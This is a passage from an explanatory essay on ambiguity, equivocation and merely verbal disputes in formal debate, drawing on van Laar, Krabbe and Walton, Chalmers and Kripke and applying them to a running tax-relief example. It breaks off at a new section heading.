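This second reply depends on the kind of ambiguity. "Stopping at a red light is obligatory, and so is helping someone in need" sounds natural, because "obligatory" has a sense that covers both. "The biologist and the financier both work at a bank" sounds like a joke if the biologist works beside a river. The paper argues that words like "obligatory" are the ones that mislead people, because their senses are close enough to confuse. For the same reason, the attacker may have a reasonable reply, so the paper doesn't count Hamblin's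 argument as a straightforward fallacy.

A distinction can also fail when one sense implies the other. Suppose an attacker argues that Donald is a duck, that ducks are female, and that Donald is therefore female. The defender concedes both premises, then says that Donald is a duck in the specific sense while ducks in the general sense are female. This doesn't help, because any duck in the specific sense is also a duck in the general sense. The attacker can appeal to this relation, which the paper calls a *meaning postulate*, and the conclusion still follows. In the tax dispute, a defender who separates "durable in law" from "durable in effect" would lose the same way if everything durable in law had to be durable in effect.

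### Does a rewording clarify the premise or change it?

The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess developed a method for making a sentence more precise, which involves listing its possible readings in context. *The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions* applies the method to "The *Santa Maria* was fast", said of Columbus's ship. The speaker might be comparing the ship with modern sailing boats or with other fifteenth-century ships. In either case, "fast" might describe how quickly it actually sailed or how quickly it could sail.

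| | Actually sailed fast | Could sail fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compared with a modern sailing boat | no | no |
| Compared with other ships of its century | no, because smaller ships accompanied it | yes |

(The full list has six readings, because the speaker might settle the comparison and leave the other question open.) The listener in the example accepts only one of the four readings in the table, so the original sentence isn't precise enough for them to accept or reject. As under Aristotle's rule, they could answer plainly if they accepted all or none of the relevant readings.

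Van Laar, in *Ambiguity in a Dialectical Perspective* (2001), adapts a definition from Naess that can help to sort the defender's rewordings. Let $P(S)$ be the set of propositions that a sentence $S$ can express in a given context. Then $S$ is a less ambiguous version of $T$ if

$$P(S) \subsetneq P(T)$$

In words, $S$ can express only things that $T$ could also express, and $T$ could express at least one more.

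"A fine rules out a relief that households keep" passes this test as a version of "a fine rules out a durable relief", because it picks out one meaning of "durable". "A deficit allows Brussels to impose a fine" fails as a version of "a deficit results in a fine", since "results in" doesn't ordinarily mean "allows", and "a deficit probably results in a fine" fails too. A sensible record would therefore replace the original with the clarified sentence in the first case, but enter the other two as new statements and mark the premise they reword as refused. If the debaters disagree about what a sentence can mean, they need a procedure for settling that.

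### The man who pushed his car

Pragma-dialectics, Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst's theory of argument, has a rule that debaters must not use unclear or "confusingly ambiguous" wording and must interpret each other's wording carefully and accurately. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst also proposed that a debater has the right to ask for a *usage declarative*, a statement of how the other debater is using an expression, and that the other has a duty to provide it.

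Van Laar thinks this describes how ideal debaters behave but leaves out how one debater should accuse another of breaking the rule. Real debaters can't always avoid ambiguity, because they don't know how the other side will read their words. He compares an ambiguous statement to a foul in football, which breaks the rules but is still part of the match. Repeating the statement after the other side has objected is more like putting a second ball on the pitch.

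Van Laar's main example comes from a Dutch court case. A man called W.B. had lost his driving licence and had been drinking beer. He thought his car wasn't safe where it was, so he walked beside it and pushed it towards a nearby car park with the engine running, and the police arrested him. In van Laar's reconstruction, W.B.'s lawyer argues that W.B. did not drive, and that the court has grounds to convict him only if he did.

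| Sense of "drive" | "W.B. did not drive." | "There are grounds to convict him only if he drove." |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | the judge accepts it | the judge rejects it |
| Wide, as in the law | the judge rejects it | the judge accepts it |

As in the iceberg debate, no single sense makes both premises acceptable, so the lawyer's argument fails.

*Ambiguity in argument* (van Laar, 2010) calls an ambiguity like this *active*, meaning that it can lead to misunderstanding or equivocation. The definition in van Laar's earlier *The dialectic of ambiguity* (2003) has both a linguistic clause and a relevance clause, so having two dictionary meanings is not enough. For example, "drive" can also mean hitting a golf ball, but that meaning would not confuse anyone in the courtroom.

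In the 2001 model, Black argues for a thesis and White, who doubts it, concedes or challenges Black's reasons. W.B.'s lawyer is Black and the judge is White. An attacker who puts premises to a defender is also in Black's position. Only White may raise a charge of ambiguity, and the charge goes like this:

1. White names a sentence that Black has just used and states each of its possible readings in separate words.
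2. Black either restates the whole argument in clearer words or first tests White's list. Van Laar imagines a machine for this, which checks whether the language allows each reading and whether the readings differ.
3. If the list fails, White must withdraw the charge. If it passes, Black must restate the argument.
4. Black may choose different wording from White's. White can test that in turn, and if it fails, Black has to use White's wording.
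5. Black may not use the original sentence again unless White withdraws the charge.

When Black restates the argument, the model replaces everything in Black's store with the clarified version, so the ambiguous premise disappears from the record.

White has to make the charge in the move immediately after Black's argument. This rule is stricter than *Distinguo*, which lets a defender split a concession made much earlier. The rule has the same advantage as Aristotle's preference for early distinctions, because White objects before seeing how Black will use the sentence.

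Black has no similar charge to make against White, and van Laar explains that Black doesn't need one. If White concedes something vague, Black can propose a more precise version as the next premise and see whether White accepts it. An attacker can do the same with a defender's hedged or vague answer. The 2010 model nevertheless lets either side criticise the other's wording and correct its own.

Several of the rules discourage frivolous charges. White has to include the readings when charging that a sentence is ambiguous, rather than just complain that it is unclear, and has to withdraw the charge if the readings fail the test. White also can't call a sentence ambiguous after proposing it as a clarification, and neither side can run the same test twice. White can make the more serious charge of equivocation by adding that Black will lose whichever reading Black chooses. If Black then clarifies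 the argument and wins, White has to withdraw that charge.

These limits seem too weak for a debate before a judge with little time. Van Laar's machine doesn't exist, so the judge would have to decide which readings the language allows. Where this is unclear, as he thinks it is with "drive", the charge succeeds, on the principle that Black is trying to persuade White and should use words as White understands them. An inventive White could find a borderline ambiguity in almost every premise, and Black would have to restate the argument each time. The 2010 paper adds measures against nitpicking to address this problem.

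### When can a defender take a concession back?

Krabbe thinks that no simple rule about withdrawal can be right. In his example, an attacker asks whether a witness is trustworthy, and the defender says yes. When the attacker concludes that they should believe the witness's statement, the defender replies that perhaps the witness isn't really trustworthy. If players may withdraw anything at any time, as in Hamblin's system, an attacker can never rely on a concession for long enough to complete a contradiction. But a ban on withdrawal would defeat the purpose of critical discussion, which begins with a disagreement and succeeds only if someone gives up either the thesis or their doubt about it. It would also be unreasonable never to take anything back, even when faced with good arguments.

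Krabbe summarises and extends the answer he and Walton gave in their 1995 book *Commitment in Dialogue*, which is that the rules for withdrawing a commitment should depend partly on what kind of commitment it is. His examples are about whether good skating weather will last and whether an almanac is a reliable guide to the weather.

| Kind of commitment | Can the player withdraw it? |
| --- | --- |
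| An assertion, which the player must defend if challenged | Yes, but the player also loses the reasons connected with it. Withdrawing the thesis loses the debate. |
| A free concession, such as granting that the almanac predicts good weather | Yes, without explanation, in the more permissive kinds of dialogue. |
| A presumption, such as the general reliability of the almanac | Yes, but the player must justify the withdrawal. |
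| A fixed concession, such as a principle the two sides have agreed to use throughout | No. Rejecting it means leaving the dialogue. |

A player doesn't have to defend a concession that isn't also an assertion. If the defender grants that the almanac is right, the attacker can't ask "Why do you think so?", because the defender only agreed to let the attacker use the statement.

Withdrawing even a free concession can force a debater to find a new argument. In one of Krabbe's dialogues, Wilma argues that the good weather will last because the almanac predicts a good skating season. Bruce replies that the almanac also predicts a storm. When Wilma asks why anyone should trust the almanac, Bruce points out that her own argument depends on it. She can stop trusting it, but then she needs another argument, so she turns to the weather reports.

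Withdrawals can also spread backwards. A player who accepts every premise of an argument must accept its conclusion, so to reject the conclusion they have to withdraw a premise. If that premise was supported by another argument, they have to withdraw one of that argument's premises too. This continues until they reach a premise they can give up, but they may find that every remaining premise is either fixed or needed for their own case.

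Walton and Krabbe also allow a permissive dialogue to contain a strict one. Suppose that in the tax dispute the defender has conceded that there is a deficit and that "a deficit results in a fine", but refuses to concede the fine. The attacker can demand a strict dialogue on that point alone, in which neither side may withdraw anything until it ends. If the attacker wins, the defender must concede the fine. Once they return to the permissive dialogue, the defender can withdraw that concession only by also withdrawing one of the earlier concessions the attacker used to establish the fine.

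This deals with a defender who changes their mind whenever they are about to lose. It doesn't help much against one who conceded only that a deficit *allows* a fine, because it holds that defender to the weaker wording.

### One exchange under two sets of rules

Suppose the defender claims there will be durable tax relief next year, then concedes that there will be a fine and that a fine rules out durable relief. The attacker asks whether the defender now accepts that there will be no durable relief. The defender wants to reply that by "durable" they meant relief that stays in the tax code, and that a fine rules out only relief that households keep.

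Under DC-type rules, the defender can't directly distinguish between senses of "durable". They reply "No commitment" to "no durable relief", and the attacker demands that they resolve the conflict, because that statement follows immediately from what they have conceded. The defender then withdraws the premise that a fine rules out a durable relief and states a narrower one at a later turn. With *Distinguo*, they can make the distinction in a single move.

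| | Defender's store under DC-type rules | Defender's store after *Distinguo* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the reply | There will be a durable relief. There will be a fine. A fine rules out a durable relief. | the same |
| At the end | There will be a durable relief. There will be a fine. A fine rules out a relief that households keep. | There will be a relief that is durable in law. There will be a fine. A fine rules out a relief that is durable in effect. |

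Neither final store contains a contradiction, and the premise about the fine differs only in wording. The stores also differ in the thesis, which under DC-type rules still contains the unexplained word "durable". The attacker can ask the defender to accept that durable relief means relief that households keep, and the defender can refuse without offering another meaning. After *Distinguo*, the defender is committed to the legal sense of the word, and the attacker can tell the judge how little the original promise now amounts to.

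Under the DC-type rules, the defender must openly withdraw a premise they had accepted. With *Distinguo*, however, the defender can present the new wording as what they meant all along, and the rules don't require any check that this is true.

If the defender entered a strict dialogue of Walton and Krabbe's kind with all three original statements in the store, the attacker would win whether or not the defender had used "durable" in two senses. The defender could not withdraw the premise about the fine, and, as *The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions* points out, the strict rules give a player no way to object to an ambiguous word.

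## How can one tell whether a disagreement over a premise is merely verbal?

In *Pragmatism* (1907), the philosopher William James describes an argument about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The squirrel is on the trunk of a tree, and the man walks quickly round the tree. The squirrel moves too, keeping the trunk between them, and both always face the tree. James answers that it depends on what "going round" means. The man does go round the squirrel if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, and then north again, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it, on its left and in front again. Everyone in the argument agrees about where the man and the squirrel are at each moment, so once they separate the two senses they have nothing left to argue about.

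A defender who says "we only differ over what 'durable' means" is claiming that the tax-relief dispute is merely verbal, which may be false. Mackenzie's *Distinguo* lets a defender record two senses of a word, but it includes no test of whether the two sides agree about everything else.

### What makes a dispute verbal?

Suppose one party asserts a sentence $S$ and the other rejects it. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls the dispute verbal if they disagree about the meaning of some expression $T$ in $S$, and disagree over $S$ only because of that. If they also disagree over $S$ for a reason other than language, it is only partly verbal.

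A simpler definition counts a dispute over $S$ as verbal when the two parties mean different things by $S$ and agree on whether each of those things is true. Chalmers calls such disputes narrowly verbal and thinks the definition leaves some cases out. Suppose both people in the squirrel argument intend to use "go round" however their community uses it, and the community gives it only one meaning. They then mean the same thing and one of them is wrong about what the phrase means, but the argument is as pointless as before. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, quotes a more everyday example from Brendan Balcerak Jackson. Guido, a native German speaker, denies in English that seven billion people live on earth, because he takes "billion" to mean a million million, as *Billion* does in German. What he says is false in English, but he doesn't disagree with anyone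 about the population.

Whether a dispute is verbal also depends on what the parties already agree about. If two people agree that the man went round some animal, but one thinks it was a squirrel and the other thinks it was a mouse, their dispute over "the man goes round the squirrel" is about the facts. So nobody can tell whether a dispute over "a fine rules out a durable relief" is verbal from that sentence alone.

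### The method of elimination

People often can't say exactly what they mean by a word, so a test that asked them for definitions would often fail. Chalmers proposes that they stop using the word and see what is left of the dispute:

1. Bar $T$, along with any words that both sides accept as its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence $S'$ in the remaining vocabulary that the parties disagree about. This disagreement must not itself be verbal, and it must be part of the dispute over $S$.
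3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute over $S$ is not wholly verbal, or at least there is a real dispute close by. If there is none, the dispute is wholly verbal, unless the language has simply run out of words for it.

The second step must exclude unrelated disagreements. In Chalmers's working version, the dispute over $S'$ is part of the dispute over $S$ if the parties, when reasonable, would agree that $S$ is true if they agreed that $S'$ is true, and would agree that $S$ is false if they agreed that $S'$ is false.

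For example, suppose two people disagree about whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer. If they stop using the word "murderer", they will probably still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife, so their dispute isn't wholly verbal. If they disagree about whether Pluto is a planet and stop using the word "planet", they may find nothing else about Pluto to disagree on. They might still disagree about whether astronomers should respect tradition, but resolving that would settle the dispute over Pluto only by determining how to use "planet", so Chalmers doesn't count it as part of that dispute.

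When each side has offered its own definition, the parties can use a variant that Chalmers calls the subscript gambit. Suppose one says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and the other says it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. They call these freedom₁ and freedom₂ and stop using "freedom" by itself. If they then disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, they have a substantive disagreement. If they agree on everything about both, the original dispute was verbal. If one of them still asks which of the two is *really* freedom, Chalmers thinks this can only be a question about how people use the word, to be answered by studying usage.

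### Testing "we only differ over 'durable'"

Suppose the defender has claimed that there will be a durable tax relief and has conceded the deficit and the fine. The attacker puts forward the last premise, "a fine rules out a durable relief". The defender refuses it and says that the two of them differ only over the word "durable". The attacker therefore bars "durable", "lasting" and "permanent", and asks how long the lower tax rate will stay in force if Brussels imposes the fine. The defender's reply might be false, true or half true:

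| How long the attacker expects the lower rate to last | How long the defender expects it to last | Attacker's minimum for "durable" | Defender's minimum for "durable" | The dispute is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 6 years | 5 years | 5 years | about the facts |
| 2 years | 2 years | 5 years | 2 years | wholly verbal |
| 1 year | 6 years | 10 years | 2 years | partly verbal |

In the first case, a disagreement remains. The attacker can restate the premise as "if Brussels imposes a fine, the lower rate will be gone within five years". The defender can still deny it, but must now argue about tax policy. The attacker must also get the thesis restated as a claim that the lower rate will last at least five years. Otherwise, the new premise contradicts the thesis only with a linking premise about the word "durable".

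In the second case no substantive disagreement remains, and the defender is right. Both sides accept that a fine rules out relief lasting five years but not relief lasting two, so "durable relief" and "no durable relief" contradict each other only in wording.

In the third case, if both sides came to agree that the relief would last one year, neither would call it durable, and the defender would have to accept the premise. If they came to agree on six years, they would still disagree over the word. An attacker who can prove their own forecast therefore doesn't need to settle what "durable" means.

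A surviving disagreement can also mislead. Suppose both sides expect the lower rate to last three years. The defender, whose minimum for "durable" is two years, calls that durable, and the attacker, whose minimum is five, doesn't. They also disagree about the next election. The defender expects the government to win, and thinks the rate would last only a year if it lost. The attacker expects the government to lose, and thinks the rate would last ten years if it won. If they agreed that the government would win, both would call the relief durable, and if they agreed that it would lose, neither would. The election therefore passes the working test for being part of the dispute, although the sides agree about how long the rate will last. Chalmers mentions cases of this form, but thinks they are uncommon and do little harm, because the parties at least end up discussing something real. A judge,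 however, could wrongly conclude that the defender's "we only differ over the word" was an evasion.

A defender may also concede the premise and later say that they understood "durable" differently from the attacker. Chalmers calls this a merely verbal agreement, in which two people accept the same sentence only because they read it differently. But the attacker is trying to show that the defender's own statements contradict each other, which depends on whether the defender used "durable" in the same sense both times. To test this by elimination, the attacker should ask the defender to restate both the thesis and the concession without the word. If the thesis becomes "the lower rate will last at least two years" and the concession becomes "a fine means that it will be gone within five", the two are consistent. If the concession instead becomes "a fine means that it will be gone in less than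 two", they contradict each other once there is a fine, and the refutation succeeds even if the attacker took "durable" to mean ten years.

### When there are no other words

If a language had only one descriptive word, "tall", its speakers couldn't apply the method to a dispute over who is tall, because barring the word would leave them nothing to say. The dispute could still be real. English has far more words, but Chalmers thinks there is a similar problem with a few very basic concepts.

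Chalmers's main example is a dispute about which acts are right, between a follower of Kant, who judges acts by whether they follow certain duties, and a consequentialist, who judges them by their results. If they stop using the word "right", they can still disagree about what people ought to do. If they also stop using "ought" and every other moral word, they may find that they agree on all the nonmoral facts about an act. That doesn't show that their dispute is verbal, since they may have reached what Chalmers calls bedrock, a real dispute over a concept so basic that nobody can state it in more basic terms. Other concepts that may be this basic are consciousness (two people might agree on everything else about mice but not on whether mice are conscious) and existence.

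When the parties can't find a suitable $S'$, they have to decide on other grounds whether the dispute is verbal or bedrock. Chalmers admits that he has no foolproof way to do this. One sign that a concept is bedrock is that analyses of other concepts often use it, but it is hard to analyze itself.

"Durable" is not a bedrock term. Chalmers says that two people who agree on everything else about a vehicle but not on whether it is a car differ only over the word. The same goes for two people who agree on every future tax bill but still disagree about "durable". But suppose the defender claims that the tax relief is *fair*, and the attacker replies that no relief is fair if most of the money goes to the rich. They may agree on exactly who gains and how much, and have no neutral words left for what they disagree about. The judge shouldn't call that dispute verbal or treat the defender as evasive.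 The attacker has to argue for the premise in moral terms.

Speaks (2023), in *Verbal disputes about the content of experience*, is less sure than Chalmers that bedrock disputes are rare, and doubts that anyone can give a useful general criterion for them. He does offer the partial criterion that no technical term of philosophy is bedrock. Philosophers had to introduce each such term using older words, so if two people agree on everything they can say in the older words, they can only be disagreeing about how to use the new one. By the same reasoning, a term a debater coins during a debate can't be bedrock unless the words used to introduce it are.

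Speaks also describes a failure that he compares to a bump in a rug. The parties replace the disputed term, then have a verbal dispute about the replacement. In the tax debate, the attacker might replace "durable" with "in force for five years". The defender could answer that a rate can stay in force while a surcharge takes the money back. The attacker then has to bar "in force" as well, and ask what an average household will pay in tax each year. That probably ends the exchange, because both sides can answer with numbers. If the disputed term were "fair", the parties could go on disputing each replacement indefinitely.

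### Rival accounts

Hirsch (2005), in *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, tests whether a dispute is verbal by imagining a community for each side in which everyone talks as that side does, rather than by barring the disputed words. The dispute is verbal if each side would be speaking the truth in its own community's language. For example, an acquaintance of his insisted that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. If a whole community talked as she does, the most plausible interpretation would be that their word "cup" covers glasses too, so that what they say is true. Otherwise they would all be making inexplicable mistakes about objects in plain view. Hirsch relies here on the *principle of charity*, which favours interpretations that make a community's shared assertions true or at least reasonable.

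Hirsch thinks that most disputes fail this test, which would be far too generous if it made everyone right about everything. For example, a friend of his claims that a ball thrown into the air hits the ground much faster than it left the hand. Experiments would lead the friend, or a whole community that agreed with him, to retract the claim. An interpretation that made the claim true would make the retraction a mistake, so it isn't charitable. Hirsch calls this consideration "charity to retraction".

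It suggests a quick question the attacker can ask the defender, "If my forecast turned out to be right, would you withdraw the claim that the relief is durable?" In the first and third cases in the table, an honest defender would say yes, because they also think one year of relief is too short to count as durable. In the second, they would say no, because they already agree with the forecast. A yes therefore shows that the dispute is at least partly about the facts, without the attacker having to look for a replacement sentence.

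Hirsch and Chalmers differ about what to do with a verbal dispute once someone has found it. Hirsch thinks ordinary language settles it, so his acquaintance is wrong about what counts as a cup in ordinary English. By that standard, a defender who calls a two-year tax cut durable could lose the debate over a word, although both sides agree about the taxes. Chalmers would see little point in that verdict unless something important depended on how people use "durable".

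Under Carrie Jenkins's definition, which Cohnitz also quotes, a dispute is merely verbal if the parties are sincerely engaged in what looks like a dispute but don't disagree about its subject matter. They only seem to disagree because they use some piece of language differently. The word "sincerely" is meant to exclude actors and people playing devil's advocate. That requirement suits debate poorly, because a debater may be defending an assigned answer they don't believe. A judge would have to ask whether the positions themselves differ in substance, whatever the debaters think.

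Miller (2022), in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, objects that Jenkins doesn't explain how to identify the subject matter. He describes two people who argue over whether Bernie Sanders won "the election" with 79.6% of the vote or 69.8%. Both figures are correct, because one person means the Alaskan primary and the other the Hawaiian one. Miller replaces the subject matter with the parties' *common ground*, which is what they both accept for the purposes of the conversation, believe each other to accept, and so on. The dispute is merely verbal if both claims are already part of the common ground and neither speaker realises that the other's claim is. In a formal debate, the statements that appear in both commitment stores would be a reasonable substitute for the common ground.

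On Balcerak Jackson's account, as Miller reports it, a dispute is verbal when nobody can identify a question that both parties accept and are trying to answer. In the pub example, one speaker is answering a question about Alaska and the other a question about Hawaii. This may be the easiest account for a judge to use, since the judge can ask each debater to write down the question they are answering and compare the two.

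Another test is whether each side can translate everything the other says into its own terms and then accept it. If both can, the dispute looks verbal. Chalmers thinks this test works for ordinary expressions but not for bedrock ones. Restall (2015), in *Merely Verbal Disputes and Coordinating on Logical Constants*, suggests that in a certain sense people might be unable to have a merely verbal dispute about logical words such as "and", "not" and "some". This would help attackers, because every refutation by contradiction ends with a statement and its negation, and a defender couldn't escape by claiming a private meaning for "not".

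Cohnitz accepts most of Chalmers's approach but rejects his treatment of bedrock. He distinguishes *shallow* conceptual disagreements from *deep* ones. A shallow disagreement disappears once the parties separate two senses that both can grasp. In a deep disagreement, the parties use a basic term with different meanings, but separating the senses available to them doesn't help. Only shallow disagreements can produce a merely verbal dispute. In deep ones, the parties are still talking past each other, but they can't discover this by rewording.

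The accounts differ on an example that Cohnitz takes from another of Chalmers's papers. Two apples lie on an otherwise bare table. Humans say there are exactly two objects on it. Martians, who count any two objects as forming a further object, say there are three.

| Account | Is the dispute merely verbal? |
| --- | --- |
| Hirsch | Yes. Each side speaks the truth in its own language, and in plain English the answer is two. |
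| Chalmers | Not if both sides are using the same bedrock concept of existence. Otherwise it probably is. |
| Cohnitz | Not if each side has its own basic concept of existence and can't acquire the other's. But they don't disagree about the facts either. |
| Restall | Possibly not, because "there are" is a logical expression. |

We can't use Jenkins's and Balcerak Jackson's definitions to tell whether a disagreement is merely verbal until someone says what the subject or the question is. But the two sides can't agree on whether there is a third object or only another way of counting.

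Cohnitz's deep disagreements are the most worrying possibility for debate. When two honest debaters run out of neutral words, they might be having a real dispute or might be using "fair" with two different basic meanings, and a judge can't tell which by using the method of elimination. *A Puzzle About Disputes and Disagreements* (2015) gives another reason not to expect a perfect test. It sets out four individually plausible principles for telling real disagreements from verbal ones and argues that they can't all be right.

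These problems mostly affect philosophy's hardest cases. The accounts share a core, which the philosopher Knoll describes as widely agreed. In a merely verbal dispute, the parties use a key expression differently but have no relevant disagreement about the subject. That description is usually enough for judging a dispute over a word like "durable".

### Disputes about how to use a word

A verbal dispute can still matter. Chalmers mentions a Monty Python sketch in which a customer pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is only getting contradiction. Whether he got what he paid for depends on what counts as an "argument". Similarly, if the defender is a politician who promised voters durable tax relief, the voters may reasonably want to know whether two years is enough to keep the promise, even though nobody disputes that the relief lasts two years.

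People can also disagree about what a word *ought* to mean. Chalmers thinks this is the best way to understand the astronomers' dispute over Pluto, and he gives free will as another example. Someone who thinks talk of free will encourages vengeful punishment has a reason to define it so demandingly that nobody has it, while someone who finds the idea useful for judging actions has a reason to define it more modestly. Their disagreement about what to do is real, although they express it as a disagreement about what free will is.

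Philosophers call this kind of exchange a *metalinguistic negotiation*, a term associated with David Plunkett and Tim Sundell. Miller quotes another philosopher's definition of it as communication about how people should use an expression, and says that one can treat such disputes as substantive disputes about language.

Suppose the law lets the government borrow to pay for a tax relief only if the relief is "durable". Both sides expect the relief to last two years, but the defender calls it durable and the attacker doesn't. Eliminating the word shows that they disagree about whether the government should be free to borrow for a two-year tax cut, though not about what will happen. On Chalmers's rules, this policy disagreement isn't part of the original dispute, because it bears on "the relief is durable" only through what "durable" should mean. The original dispute is therefore wholly verbal,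 but a judge who dismissed it would be ignoring the decision that depends on it.

People who argue about whether some act is torture may be arguing about both the act and the word, even if they think they are arguing only about the act. If an interrogator's punishment depends on whether the act was "torture", they may agree on every detail of it and still be right to go on arguing.

None of this gives the attacker a contradiction, because the claim that two years *should* count as durable is consistent with everything else in the defender's store. But the defender must now give the judge a reason for using the word that way, and "I just use it differently" isn't one. A defender could also abuse the idea of negotiation by saying that a failed forecast was really a proposal about the word "durable". The judge can check whether anything, such as a law or a promise, depended on the word when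 the defender first used it. If nothing did, the defender was probably making a forecast.

### Elimination as a rule of debate

Chalmers designed the method for people who want to understand their disagreement, and a defender who is about to lose may not want to. If the attacker asks how long the lower rate will stay in force, the defender can object to "in force", then to "rate", and then to whatever wording the attacker tries next. If the attacker has to find words that the defender will accept, the defender can keep refusing.

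It would be better to make whoever calls the dispute verbal show that it is. A defender who says "we only differ over 'durable'" would have to state, without that word, what both sides expect to happen, and the attacker could then accept the statement or point to a difference. Van Laar's rule that a debater who alleges ambiguity must list the readings works on the same principle. If the defender can't or won't produce such a statement, the judge would treat the refusal of the premise as an ordinary disagreement, which both sides must then argue. The exception is a defender who claims to have reached a bedrock concept, one too basic to replace with other words, and that defender should have to name the concept.

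One good example is enough to show that a disagreement survives rewording, but to show that none survives, the parties would have to check everything they might disagree about, and a debate is too short for that. If the attacker has tried two replacement sentences and the defender has agreed to both, the judge has learned only that the dispute *may* be verbal. A rule that ended the debate at that point would reward defenders for agreeing quickly to whatever the attacker tried first.

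The judge also needs to know whether a remaining disagreement bears on the original one. A judge who knows too little about taxes to tell can ask each debater two questions: "If you agreed with your opponent about this, would you change your mind about the premise?" and "What would you say if your opponent agreed with you?" The answers go into the commitment stores, so a defender who says the tax cut's length is irrelevant to whether it is durable can't later rely on its length.

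A dishonest defender can still choose whichever answer suits the argument so far. If the defender is an AI system that the attacker can cross-examine, the attacker can avoid this problem by asking a copy of the defender as it was when it made the opening claim how long a tax relief must last to be durable.

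## Does accepting a statement commit a speaker to its paraphrases?

Suppose the copy answers that a tax relief must last at least two years to count as durable. The attacker can then replace the opening claim, "next year will bring a durable tax relief", with "next year will bring a tax relief that lasts at least two years", and argue against that. The defender never said the second sentence, but the attacker assumes that anyone who accepts a sentence has also accepted any other sentence with the same meaning. People make this assumption whenever they summarise what someone said, but it can fail even for words that seem to be perfect synonyms.

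### Lawyers and attorneys

If a defender has conceded that lawyers are wealthy, an attacker can surely go on to argue from "attorneys are wealthy". But compare these two sentences:

- No one doubts that whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that lawyers are wealthy.
- No one doubts that whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that attorneys are wealthy.

The first seems plainly true. The second is false if even one person doubts it, and some philosophers do. They think someone could believe that lawyers are wealthy without believing that attorneys are, for instance by taking "attorney" to mean a law student. Replacing a word with its synonym therefore seems to have turned a truth into a falsehood. The philosopher Benson Mates first raised this puzzle in a passing remark in a 1950 paper (Durand and Rattan 2022).

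The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications of the Logistic Method* describes a reply by the logician Alonzo Church. If a language had a single word, "shmoyer", for both "lawyer" and "attorney", the two sentences would have the same translation into that language. One sentence can't be both true and false, so Church concluded that the English sentences can't differ in truth either. In his view, people who think they doubt the second sentence really doubt something about English words, such as whether "lawyer" applies to everyone "attorney" applies to. Tyler Burge objected that this doubt leads back to the original one, because it is a truism that "attorney" applies to exactly the attorneys. But someone who doesn't know what "attorney" means can't use the truism, according to the encyclopedia.

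Replacing a phrase with its paraphrase can fail in reports of what people believe or doubt, which are common in debates. Suppose the two sides have agreed that "durable" means "lasting at least two years", and the defender concedes that voters believe the relief is durable. The attacker shouldn't infer that voters believe it will last at least two years, since the voters had no part in the agreement. If the defender concedes that the relief is durable, though, the attacker can infer that it will last at least two years.

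### Pierre and London

*A Puzzle About Belief* (Saul Kripke, 1979) describes a problem that affects plain sentences too. Pierre, who speaks only French, has heard of a city called Londres and says "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). He then moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours without translating anything into French, and comes to accept "London is not pretty". He still says "Londres est jolie" because he doesn't realise that London is Londres.

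Kripke states two principles that people normally use without noticing. The *disquotational principle* says that if a normal speaker of English sincerely accepts a sentence $p$ after reflection, that speaker believes that $p$. (The same holds for French speakers and French sentences.) The *principle of translation* says that if a sentence is true in one language, any translation of it is true in the other. Together they produce a contradiction:

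1. Pierre sincerely says "Londres est jolie".
2. By disquotation in French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
3. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
4. Pierre also sincerely accepts "London is not pretty".
5. By disquotation in English, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.

Each step seems right, yet Pierre could be a leading logician and still be unable to notice the conflict. Kripke finds every way out unattractive. If we say Pierre no longer believes that London is pretty, we must say he changed his mind, though he has withdrawn nothing. If we say he doesn't believe that London is not pretty, we treat him differently from neighbours who speak the same English and know the same facts. If we deny him both beliefs, we face both problems, and if we grant him both, we wrongly accuse him of inconsistency.

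A stronger form of the disquotational principle adds that a speaker who doesn't accept a sentence, and isn't hiding anything, lacks the belief it expresses. Pierre doesn't accept "London is pretty", so he doesn't believe that London is pretty. But by step 3 he does believe it, so the people describing Pierre have contradicted themselves.

The puzzle can also arise within a single language. Peter learns that Paderewski was a famous pianist and accepts "Paderewski had musical talent". Later he hears of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski. Because he doubts that politicians are musical, he wrongly assumes that this is a different man and accepts "Paderewski had no musical talent".

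Kripke doesn't claim to have a solution, but he distinguishes Pierre from someone who accepts "Jones is a doctor" but not "Jones is a physician". That person either doesn't understand one of the words or can correct the mistake by thinking about it. Pierre can't, because he needs to learn a fact about the world.

### What Pierre would have to answer for

One could describe Pierre's situation fully by listing the sentences he accepts in each language. Kripke says such a list does not solve the puzzle, because it leaves open whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. A debater's commitment store is a list of this sort, but nobody in a debate has to settle what the debater believes. The judge needs to know only whether the statements on the list are consistent.

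If Pierre were the defender, his store would contain "Londres est jolie" and "London is not pretty". The attacker would need the linking premise that Londres is London, and could prove it with an atlas. Before seeing the atlas, Pierre has no reason to withdraw either statement, and his ignorance excuses him for having made both. He lacks "information, not logical acumen", as Kripke puts it. Once he has seen the atlas, he has to withdraw one of them.

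Similarly, a defender in the tax dispute might say that the relief will last until the next election and also that it will be gone by June. If the election is in September, the two statements conflict, but a defender who had the date wrong could not have seen that by thinking harder. The attacker should supply the date, and the defender should then revise one of the statements. A defender who accepts that a deficit results in a fine but not that it results in a financial penalty is more like the person who accepts "doctor" and refuses "physician", so the attacker can reasonably ask for an answer at once.

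The difference should also affect the penalty. Kripke observes that we blame people more for contradicting themselves than for believing something false, because anyone can in principle notice a contradiction in their own beliefs. A judge who votes against every debater caught in a contradiction would punish Pierre for not knowing that "Londres" and "London" name the same city.

### Reporting a claim in someone else's terms

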